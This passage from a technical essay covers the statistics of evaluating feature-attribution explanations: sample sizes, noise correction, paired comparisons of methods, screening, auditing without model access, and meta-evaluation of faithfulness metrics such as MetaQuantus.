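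Either way, the divisor can be too small, as it can for circuits. If no ranking of an input's features changes the average output by more than, say, 0.01, the ratio is mostly meaningless. It is best to set a minimum divisor beforehand and separately report the inputs whose divisor falls below it. A median is also safer than a mean, because a few very large ratios barely change it.

### How many inputs to sample

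The cumulative curve gives the share of inputs that score below each possible threshold. A standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, bounds the error of the whole curve at once. To keep the estimated curve within ε of the true one everywhere, with probability at least 1 − α, it is enough to sample

n = ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

independent inputs. At 95% confidence, that is 738 inputs for an error of 0.05 and 185 for an error of 0.1. The result makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it still holds if the evaluator picks the threshold after seeing the scores. If 12% of 738 sampled inputs fall below some threshold, the true share is between 7% and 17%.

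By the same formula, 25 inputs are enough to estimate the curve only to within 0.27. Eiras-Franco and colleagues used 25 inputs for each of their larger datasets, which is a reasonable number for averaging the gain from QGE but too few to learn much about the worst explanations.

The guarantee is more cautious than necessary for a single threshold fixed in advance. With 738 inputs, a share near 10% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points rather than 5. The difference matters in the lower tail, where an error of 5 points would be too large to be useful because the estimated 5th percentile could be anywhere between the true minimum and the true 10th percentile. Detecting very rare failures requires still larger samples. Even if none of the 738 explanations fails, the failure rate across all explanations could be as high as about 0.4%.

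### Separating noise from real variation

Some of the spread between inputs may come from the measurement. Faithfulness correlation draws random subsets of features, random comparisons draw random rankings, and LIME itself produces somewhat different explanations each time. A simple model with two levels separates the noise from the real differences:

measured score = overall mean + input's true deviation + noise.

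If the noise is independent of the true deviation, the variances add up:

observed variance = true variance between inputs + noise variance.

Repeated runs on the same input differ only through noise, so their variance estimates the noise variance. Suppose the scores of different inputs have a variance of 0.040 and repeated runs on the same input have a variance of 0.010. The true variance across inputs is then 0.040 − 0.010 = 0.030, and the true standard deviation is 0.173 rather than 0.200.

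This seemingly small correction has a larger effect on the tail. If both the true scores and the noise are normally distributed, 4.2% of true scores fall below a threshold set 0.3 below the mean, compared with 6.7% of measured scores. More than a third of the apparent failures would then be due to noise. If the noise is about equally large for all inputs, one can correct the whole distribution by multiplying each score's distance from the mean by 0.173/0.200, or 0.87.

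Noise also distorts lists of the worst inputs. An input that scores 0.4 below the mean will, on average, score only 0.3 below it on a second run, because inputs reach the bottom of the list partly by chance. Anyone who rechecks the worst cases should judge them on the new runs alone.

A similar check applies to averages over groups of inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit found on one version of a task still works on another, using 200 prompts per version. It estimates how much two measurements of the same circuit can differ just because the prompts differ, and uses this noise floor to judge whether a drop in faithfulness is real.

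If repeats reuse random seeds, the noise will seem smaller than it is. Even with different seeds, repeats reveal only random errors. Pixel-flipping with a fixed replacement returns the same QGE every time, so its noise variance is zero even where redundant features make QGE misleading.

### More inputs or more repeats

With n inputs and r runs on each, the variance of the estimated mean is

(true variance)/n + (noise variance)/(n × r).

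If the total number of runs is fixed, n × r is constant and so is the second term. The first term is smallest when n is as large as possible, so one run on each input is best for estimating a mean, however noisy the metric is.

The answer changes if each new input has its own cost, such as the time to generate an explanation. Let c be that cost, measured in metric runs. The best number of repeats is then

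r = √( c × noise variance / true variance ).

With the variances above and an explanation that takes as long as 12 metric runs, r is √(12 × 0.010/0.030), or 2.

Running each input once can be a poor way to estimate the share of inputs in a tail, even when new inputs are readily available. Sampling more inputs reduces the random error in the estimated share but doesn't remove the bias from noisy scores. The table compares ways of dividing 1,000 runs in the example above, where the true share below the threshold is 4.2%. The total error combines bias and random error.

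| Runs per input | Inputs | Standard error of the mean | Expected share below threshold | Total error of the share, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.006 | 6.7% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.008 | 5.4% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 333 | 0.010 | 5.0% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.013 | 4.7% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.018 | 4.4% | 2.1 |

Three runs per input gives the best estimate of the share but a noticeably less precise estimate of the mean. With a larger budget, more repeats per input would be better, because adding inputs reduces the random error but not the bias. Another option is to run most inputs once, repeat a few hundred of them to estimate the noise, and apply the correction from the previous section. This uses the budget more efficiently but assumes that the noise is similar across inputs.

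### Cheaper screening

A random sample shows how common poor explanations are but not which of the unsampled ones are poor. To find those, one can train a model to predict quality.

Stradiotti and colleagues' system for withholding badly explained predictions uses such a model, called REX. REX's inputs are the attribution and its measured faithfulness and stability (how much repeated explanations of one prediction differ). It needs explanations that someone has already labelled as good or bad. In the benchmark tests, an explanation counted as good if it was outside both the least faithful 10% and the least stable 10%, and was plausible according to simulated human judgements.

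REX's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen good explanation higher than a randomly chosen bad one, ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 across five datasets. REX beat all four alternatives from earlier work on every dataset. One of these alternatives, the model's confidence in its prediction, was a poor guide to the quality of the explanation.

REX also did best with real human ratings, but by a smaller margin. People who knew football rated explanations of a model that predicts whether a shot will score. The study covered 1,050 shots with five ratings each. REX's AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.53 for the best alternative and 0.5 for guessing.

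The benchmark results are weaker evidence about faithfulness than they appear. REX's inputs include the faithfulness and stability scores used to compute part of the label, so some of its success follows from how the labels were made. On a dataset about sleep stages, a version trained only on plausibility reached 0.76, close to the full version's 0.77, while one trained only on faithfulness reached 0.67. Plausibility can also conflict with faithfulness. On three of the datasets, the simulated judges objected to explanations that gave weight to features the model ought not to use, either for reasons of fairness or because the correlation might be spurious. An explanation that correctly revealed a model's bias could therefore be labeled low quality. An evaluator who only cares about faithfulness should leave plausibility out of the labels.

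In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) screen inputs to save computation. They start with a network that predicts Shapley values in a single pass, which is fast but sometimes inaccurate. A second network predicts the first one's error on each input. Where the predicted error is high, the system also estimates the Shapley values by sampling and returns a weighted average of the two estimates. Training needs no human labels, only sampled Shapley values for the training inputs, which they estimate from 12 random feature orders per input.

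The rank correlation between the predicted and actual errors (Spearman's rho) was 0.93 on one text dataset, 0.77 on another and 0.69 on census data, but only 0.23 on a dataset of news articles described by numerical features. On the news data, training 20 copies of the fast network and measuring how much they disagreed worked better (0.43). On Yelp reviews, extra computation for 20% of the inputs reduced the average error of the worst 5% of explanations by about 30%.

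"Error" means distance from the full Shapley values, not unfaithfulness. The method can therefore find inaccurate explanations from the fast network, but it cannot find inputs on which the Shapley values themselves are misleading. The same design could in principle predict a rescaled QGE instead, if someone computed it for the training inputs.

Screening works best together with random sampling, because evaluators must check some of the explanations that passed the screen to estimate how many bad ones it misses. Suppose the screen flags 1,000 of 10,000 explanations. The evaluator scores 200 flagged and 200 unflagged explanations at random, and finds that 40% of the flagged ones and 2% of the unflagged ones are poor. The estimated share of poor explanations overall is then 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage points. A plain random sample of 400 would have a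 standard error of 1.2 points, so the screen improves the estimate only slightly. It is more useful for finding bad explanations, since flagged ones are 20 times as likely to be poor as unflagged ones.

### Auditing without access to the model

All the scores so far require running the model on altered inputs. Job applicants who pool their rejection letters can't do that, because they have only a sample of inputs, decisions and explanations. How much can they check with that sample?

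Dasgupta and colleagues study two properties that such a sample might reveal. Consistency means that inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. Sufficiency means that all inputs an explanation applies to get the same prediction, even if their own explanations are different. If "contains a zebra" explains why a model labelled one photograph as savannah, sufficiency would require the model to label every photograph with a zebra as savannah.

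To estimate consistency, take each sampled input, find the others with the same explanation, and compute the share that have the same prediction. Then average over all the sampled inputs. An explanation that occurs only once cannot be checked, and the estimator gives it a zero. The mean squared error is at most

4/n + ( Σ p(π) e^(−(n − 1) p(π)) )²,

where p(π) is the share of inputs that receive explanation π. The first term is ordinary sampling error. The second comes from explanations that are too rare to have appeared twice, so the required sample grows with the number of different explanations. (For sufficiency, the p(π) in the exponent becomes the share of inputs to which π applies.)

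Dasgupta and colleagues tested the estimator on decision trees that served as their own explanations, so the true consistency was 1. For a tree with 64 possible explanations, a small sample gave an accurate estimate. For a tree with 2,048, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 inputs.

No sample is large enough to estimate consistency if every explanation is different. Highlighting every word of a film review is perfectly consistent by definition, but the estimate was 0 because no two reviews were identical. Feature attributions have the same problem, since two inputs rarely get exactly the same numbers. SHAP is perfectly consistent in theory, because its values and a fixed constant add up to the model's output, yet the estimates were between 0 and 0.03 on six datasets. Keeping only the sign of each attribution raised the estimate from 0.01 to 0.71 on Avila, but only from 0 to 0.02 on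 a dataset about heart disease. Coarser explanations are easier to check, but the result applies to the coarse version and not to the numbers that people received.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg avoid the need for identical explanations. In their framework, an explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple rule that should reproduce the classifier's decisions within it. An auditor can test the rule on any sampled inputs that fall in the region. Let λ be the share of all inputs that fall in the smallest region. They prove that, for some classifier and set of explanations, any auditing procedure needs on the order of 1/λ sampled inputs to estimate reliably how many explanations are bad. They also give a procedure that succeeds with about that many. If the smallest region contains one input in a million, the auditor can need on the order of a million inputs or more.

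In high dimensions, the regions can be far smaller than that. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a dataset of three concentric spheres, where the middle sphere has a different class from the other two. For an input on the outer sphere, any linear rule on a ball-shaped region either errs on at least a sixth of the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that maximum is less than one input in a billion.

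The spheres are an artificial example, and the lower bound concerns the worst case, so some real explanations will be easier to audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think Anchors can be auditable on tabular data with few features. But for gradient-based explanations of images, they argue convincingly that hardly any other natural image would fall within the region where the explanation holds. Their framework does not cover Shapley values, which do not come with a region or a rule.

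They conclude that an outside auditor needs more access to the model. If auditors could query it on chosen inputs, they could create as many inputs in a tiny region as necessary instead of waiting a long time for a natural one to land there. But the audit would then depend on artificial inputs, with the difficulties of choosing replacements for removed features.

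## Checking whether errors change the conclusion

Most evaluations of explanations end in a claim such as "method A explains this model better than method B". The claim rests on the difference between two average scores, and several errors affect that difference:

- Explainers such as LIME and KernelSHAP sample at random, so a second run gives different attributions.
- Metrics such as faithfulness correlation also sample at random.
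- Evaluators often remove features in large steps, which only approximates the full curve.
- The test inputs are only a sample of those the model will meet.

A larger or finer test reduces all of these errors. Others, such as the bias from an unsuitable replacement value, stay the same however many inputs the test includes, so they need a different kind of check.

### Noise from the explainer

Rerunning an explainer on the same inputs with a new random seed measures its noise. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) did this for 120 people in a census dataset, using a random forest that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Between runs, the attribution for age changed by a median of 0.00033 with KernelSHAP and 0.0022 with LIME, 6.8 times as much.

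That ratio exaggerates the difference. KernelSHAP's attributions were in units of probability and LIME's were slopes, so the raw numbers aren't comparable. As a share of each explanation's total attribution, LIME's changes were 5.1 times as large as KernelSHAP's. LIME also used only 5,000 altered inputs per explanation, while KernelSHAP used 60,000 (1,500 sets of features, each combined with 40 background rows). If LIME's noise shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, as sampling noise usually does, using 60,000 for LIME too would reduce the ratio to about 1.5.

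The noise may not matter for every use. Two runs of the same method, whether KernelSHAP or LIME, typically agreed completely on the top three features. The median correlation between their full rankings was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME.

Patel mainly asked whether rounding people's ages into a few bins changes the explanations. LIME's attribution for age changed under all six ways of rounding, but under four of them the change was no larger than the difference between two runs on the original data. Without the reruns, all six changes would have looked like effects of rounding. The same check works for comparing explanation methods. If a new seed changes LIME's average score by as much as the gap between LIME and SHAP, the test cannot rank them.

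### Large removal steps

Removing features in batches can reverse a result. Suppose an image has four segments, and two explanations give these outputs as an evaluator deletes the segments in order of importance (a lower average is better):

| Segments removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average, one at a time | Average, two at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | **0.38** | 0.43 |
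| Explanation B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 | **0.40** |

Method A ranks the most important segment first, but removing segments two at a time skips the step that would show this. Rerunning the metric won't reveal the error, because the error is the same every time. It does vary between images, so it partly averages out over a dataset, unless one method is consistently better at picking the top segment. A simple check is to halve the step size on a few dozen images and see whether the gap between the methods changes.

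### How often the difference has the wrong sign

To compare two methods, score both on the same n inputs and take the difference on each input. Let d be the true average difference and s the standard deviation of the differences. With a reasonably large sample, the chance that the measured average favours the wrong method is

P( Z < −d√n / s ),

where Z has a standard normal distribution. Suppose A is truly better by 0.01 and s is 0.1:

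| Inputs | Standard error | Chance of the wrong sign | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.020 | 31% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 16% | 17% |
| 400 | 0.005 | 2% | 52% |
| 800 | 0.0035 | 0.2% | 81% |

The last column uses the usual 5% significance level. With 100 inputs, a difference has to reach about 0.02 to be significant, which is twice the true value. A researcher who publishes only significant differences would therefore report this one as at least twice its true size.

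Scoring both methods on the same inputs makes the comparison much more precise. For example, if each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across inputs and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.875, the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. With separate inputs for each method, the standard deviation would be 0.28, and the same precision would require eight times as many inputs.

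The standard deviation s already includes noise from the explainer and the metric, so there is no need to add them separately. The exception is error from a random draw that every input shares, such as one set of masks used for a whole dataset. This error does not shrink as the dataset grows, and you can detect it only by repeating the evaluation with a new draw.

Even a well-established average is a poor predictor of the result on a single input. In this example, A scores higher than B on only about 54% of inputs if the differences are roughly normal.

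### A procedure for comparing methods

1. Before looking at the scores, choose the metric, its settings and the pairs of methods to compare.
2. Score every method on the same inputs. If an explainer or metric is random, run it several times and reduce the runs to one number per input. Patel used the median.
3. Test the differences with a paired test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test or a paired t-test. The Wilcoxon test uses ranks, so it can disagree with the averages when a few inputs have very large differences.
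4. Compute a confidence interval for the average difference with the bootstrap. Draw n inputs at random from the n in the test, with repetition, and recompute the average difference. Do this about 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.
5. Correct for the number of comparisons. Seven methods make 21 pairs, so testing each at the 5% level would produce about one false positive even if all the methods were equally good.

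The bootstrap should resample inputs, keeping all of each input's scores together. Patel's data has three KernelSHAP runs for each of 120 people. Treating the 360 runs as independent could make the interval too narrow by a factor of up to 1.7.

Holm's method is a good default for the correction because it works even when the comparisons share inputs. For m comparisons, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. For the p-values 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. The first passes and the second fails, so the third doesn't count as significant either, although it is below 0.05.

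A non-significant result does not show that two methods are equally good. That claim requires choosing a difference too small to matter, say 0.005, and checking that the whole confidence interval for the difference between the methods lies within 0.005 of zero.

### Leading methods that cannot be told apart

Some recent benchmark results are very close. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) compares variants of Integrated Gradients on ImageNet. On a ResNet-18, its FRInGe-B method had the best deletion score, 0.095 ± 0.006, and the older BlurIG had 0.096 ± 0.007. The paper marks methods as tied when their intervals overlap. A paired test would almost certainly find no significant difference here either, because even if the two methods' scores correlated at 0.9, the difference of 0.001 would have a standard error of about 0.0016.

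Checking whether two methods' intervals overlap is not generally a reliable test of whether they differ, because it ignores that both were scored on the same images. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) shows this with 565 images and a vision transformer. On pixel-flipping over the first 20% of steps, where lower is better, AttnLRP scored 6.43 (interval 6.23 to 6.62) and another version of LRP scored 6.64 (6.44 to 6.83). The intervals overlap, but the paired test still found a significant difference after Holm's correction. On top-k intersection, a localization metric, the same kind of test found no significant difference between the leader, at 0.836, and KernelSHAP, at 0.823.

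Enough inputs can establish which method ranks first without settling the order of those in the middle. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured how well seven methods' heatmaps overlap with the outlines of skin lesions in 500 images. XRAI, which scores whole regions, came first with 0.184, well ahead of LIME with 0.141. The methods in third and fourth place were statistically indistinguishable, as were those in fifth and sixth, so the data supports about five distinct ranks rather than seven.

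### How many images a ranking needs

Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tested 12 explanation methods on five datasets of 100 to 200 images each. They treated each image as a judge that ranks the methods, and measured the judges' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

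An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On photographs of cars, alpha was 0.61 for a metric that keeps the highlighted regions and hides the rest, and 0.07 for one that hides the highlighted regions. When alpha is low, a ranking from a handful of images is close to arbitrary, but an average ranking over many images can still be useful because the noise cancels.

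They also estimated how small a benchmark could be and still have the same winner as the full benchmark with 95% probability. The winner is the method that comes first on the most images. The size needed depended on the methods compared. For four backpropagation methods, 26% of the images were enough on average, while a mixed group that contained Score-CAM, RISE and SmoothGrad needed 81%. These figures assume that the full benchmark has the right winner, which 100 to 200 images cannot guarantee.

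The gap between the top two methods largely explains such differences. If one method comes first on 60% of images and the second-best method on 20%, about a dozen images are usually enough to identify the winner. If the shares are 40% and 35%, it takes about 800.

### Whether the ranking holds for other models

Testing more images of the same kind makes a result more precise for one model and dataset, but doesn't show that it holds for others. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ranked eight methods on 26 combinations of dataset, network and removal order. They called two rankings strongly correlated if Spearman's rho was above 0.8. This held in 2 of 18 comparisons when only the network changed, and in 5 of 18 when only the dataset changed. Rankings from removing the most important pixels first never correlated strongly with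 those from removing the least important first.

Some of this disagreement could be noise, since nearly tied methods among the eight can easily swap places. But LRP came last on ImageNet with one network and did much better with two others, which is hard to attribute to chance. ROAD fills in removed pixels better, but it also showed no strong correlations among the four combinations tested. However, rankings stayed nearly the same between later stages of one network's training, so a developer probably doesn't need to repeat the whole comparison after a little more training.

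Duan and colleagues combine all 26 rankings into one leaderboard, where the difference between two methods' scores is the log odds that the higher-scoring one beats the other. Input times gradient leads with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07. This gap of 0.25 means Input times gradient would win about 56% of the time. With 26 rankings, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the two methods are statistically tied.

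The claim determines what counts as the sample. For "A explains this model better than B", the sample is the test inputs. For "A explains image classifiers better than B", it is the classifiers, so a benchmark with six networks has a sample size of six, even if it uses thousands of images.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

More data makes a biased comparison more precise but not more correct. In Aksoy's study, the evaluator must choose a cut-off above which a pixel counts as highlighted. With a cut-off of 0.3, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients scores higher than LIME, 0.198 to 0.157. With 0.7, LIME scores higher, 0.157 to 0.054, and also overtakes XRAI. Another thousand images would only make both results more certain. Averaging over 19 cut-offs, as Aksoy recommends, removes the arbitrary choice, but the average still measures overlap with a lesion rather than faithfulness.

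A metric's rules can also favor one method's format. The pointing game checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the object. In *Playing the Network Backward*, KernelSHAP scored highest on this test, at 0.961. But its heatmaps give every pixel in a segment the same value, so it scored a hit if any part of its top segment touched the object. When the researchers instead drew one pixel at random from the top segment, KernelSHAP lost its lead. Similarly, Martino and Tschiatschek suspect that BlurIG does well on their insertion and deletion tests because those tests also blur the image.

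### MetaQuantus

Finding such biases one by one is slow. The MetaQuantus framework of Hedström and colleagues instead tests a metric's general behaviour. It changes either the input or the model's weights, reruns the explanation method, and scores the new explanation. A small change, such as adding noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel, leaves the predicted class the same. A disruptive change, such as much stronger noise, alters the predicted class. The framework then computes four numbers between 0 and 1, where higher is better:

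| | After a small change | After a disruptive change |
|---|---|---|
| Scores across inputs | should stay similar: average p-value of a Wilcoxon test | should differ: 1 minus the average p-value |
| Order | explanation methods should keep their ranks: share that do | scores should fall: share that do |

The average of the four is the meta-consistency score. The table gives results for ImageNet, averaged over changes to the input and to the model:

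| Metric | Methods keep their ranks | Scores fall after disruption | Meta-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.698 |
| Sparseness | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.636 |
| Pointing game | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.537 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.480 |

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what a metric that returned random numbers would score. Such a metric would keep a third of the ranks, because the ImageNet test compared three explanation methods. Half of its scores would fall, and its p-values would average 0.5. Together, these values give a meta-consistency of about 0.46, only slightly below faithfulness correlation's 0.480. This fits the earlier finding that faithfulness correlation's scores on large images are mostly sampling noise.

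Even an excellent noisy metric can reach a meta-consistency score of only about 0.88, because when a small change has no systematic effect on the metric, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. The p-values also depend on the number of inputs, because a larger test detects smaller shifts. So meta-consistency scores are comparable only between tests of the same size.

The pointing game reacts little to disruption because, when the object fills most of the image, the highest-scoring pixel is likely to land on it whatever the explanation. Hedström and colleagues found that localization metrics reacted more on a dataset with smaller objects.

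### What QGE does to the reliability score

Eiras-Franco and colleagues used the same framework to test QGE. For pixel-flipping on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, meta-consistency rose from 0.579 to 0.801. It hardly changed for two localization metrics, going from 0.599 to 0.598 and from 0.585 to 0.587.

The 0.579 is the score of QRAND-1, not ordinary pixel-flipping, and QRAND-1's single random reference adds its own noise. The improvement therefore shows that QGE is a much more reliable comparison than a single random draw, but not that it is more reliable than the raw metric. The paper describes the test as if it showed the latter.

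Most of the gain came from the share of scores that fall after disruption. This is expected because scrambling a model narrows the gap between an explanation and its inverse, and a reference without random noise makes that change easier to detect. But the test cannot detect the errors QGE makes with redundant features, because those errors are the same on every run.

### Why reliability is not validity

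Sparseness measures how concentrated an attribution is on a few features. It never runs the model, so it cannot measure faithfulness, yet it scores higher than faithfulness correlation in the table above. Hedström and colleagues don't present it as a faithfulness metric, but someone looking for one could easily pick a metric that measures something else if they relied on meta-consistency alone.

It is also debatable whether scores should fall after disruption. A good explanation of a scrambled network is still faithful to that network, so the score from a perfect faithfulness metric might not change at all. But an insertion score can fall just because the scrambled network's output for the original class is lower at every insertion step, however good the ranking is.

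MetaQuantus is therefore better for rejecting metrics than for choosing them. A metric whose ranking changes after invisible noise is added is unusable whatever it measures, but passing this test does not show that a metric measures faithfulness.

### Tests with partly known answers

The best evidence of validity comes from cases where the researchers know at least part of the right answer. One way to create such cases is to edit the model. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses this approach to test metrics for explanations that language models write in words. Suppose an edit makes a model treat Lyon as the capital of France. A good metric should then give a better score to an explanation that relies on this false fact than to one that relies on the true fact, because only the first is faithful to the edited model.

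No metric was dependable across all the tasks and models. The best metric overall replaces the model's written reasoning with meaningless filler and checks whether the answer changes. Metrics with graded scores generally did better than those with yes-or-no results. The correct answers for this test are only partly known, because an edit may not fully replace the old fact. The results also don't transfer directly to feature attributions, which need different metrics.

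For images, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds whose parts, such as beaks and wings, can be removed. The networks also train on birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not unfamiliar to them. Researchers can measure a part's importance by how much the network's output drops when that part is removed, then compare this with the attributions.

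Their in-domain single-deletion score, from 2024, applies the idea to photographs. The method divides the image into patches, trains the network further on images with patches missing, and then removes one patch at a time. The score is the rank correlation between the resulting drops in output and the patches' attributions. This largely solves the problem of strange inputs, but the further training changes the model, and single deletions miss redundant evidence.

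A metric that passes such tests is most likely to work on models similar to those tested. One that works on drawings of birds with a few separate parts may still fail on photographs, where thousands of pixels carry overlapping information. Failure is more informative, because a metric that cannot identify the right explanation in a simple, controlled case is unlikely to do better in a harder one.

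An evaluator can run a weaker test on their own model, similar to the one Zheng and colleagues ran. The evaluator starts with an explanation that clearly beats random rankings, shuffles a tenth of its features, then a quarter, then half, and checks that the average score over many inputs falls each time. A metric that fails is too noisy or insensitive to compare real methods. Passing doesn't establish that the metric is valid, because the evaluator used the same metric to choose the starting explanation.
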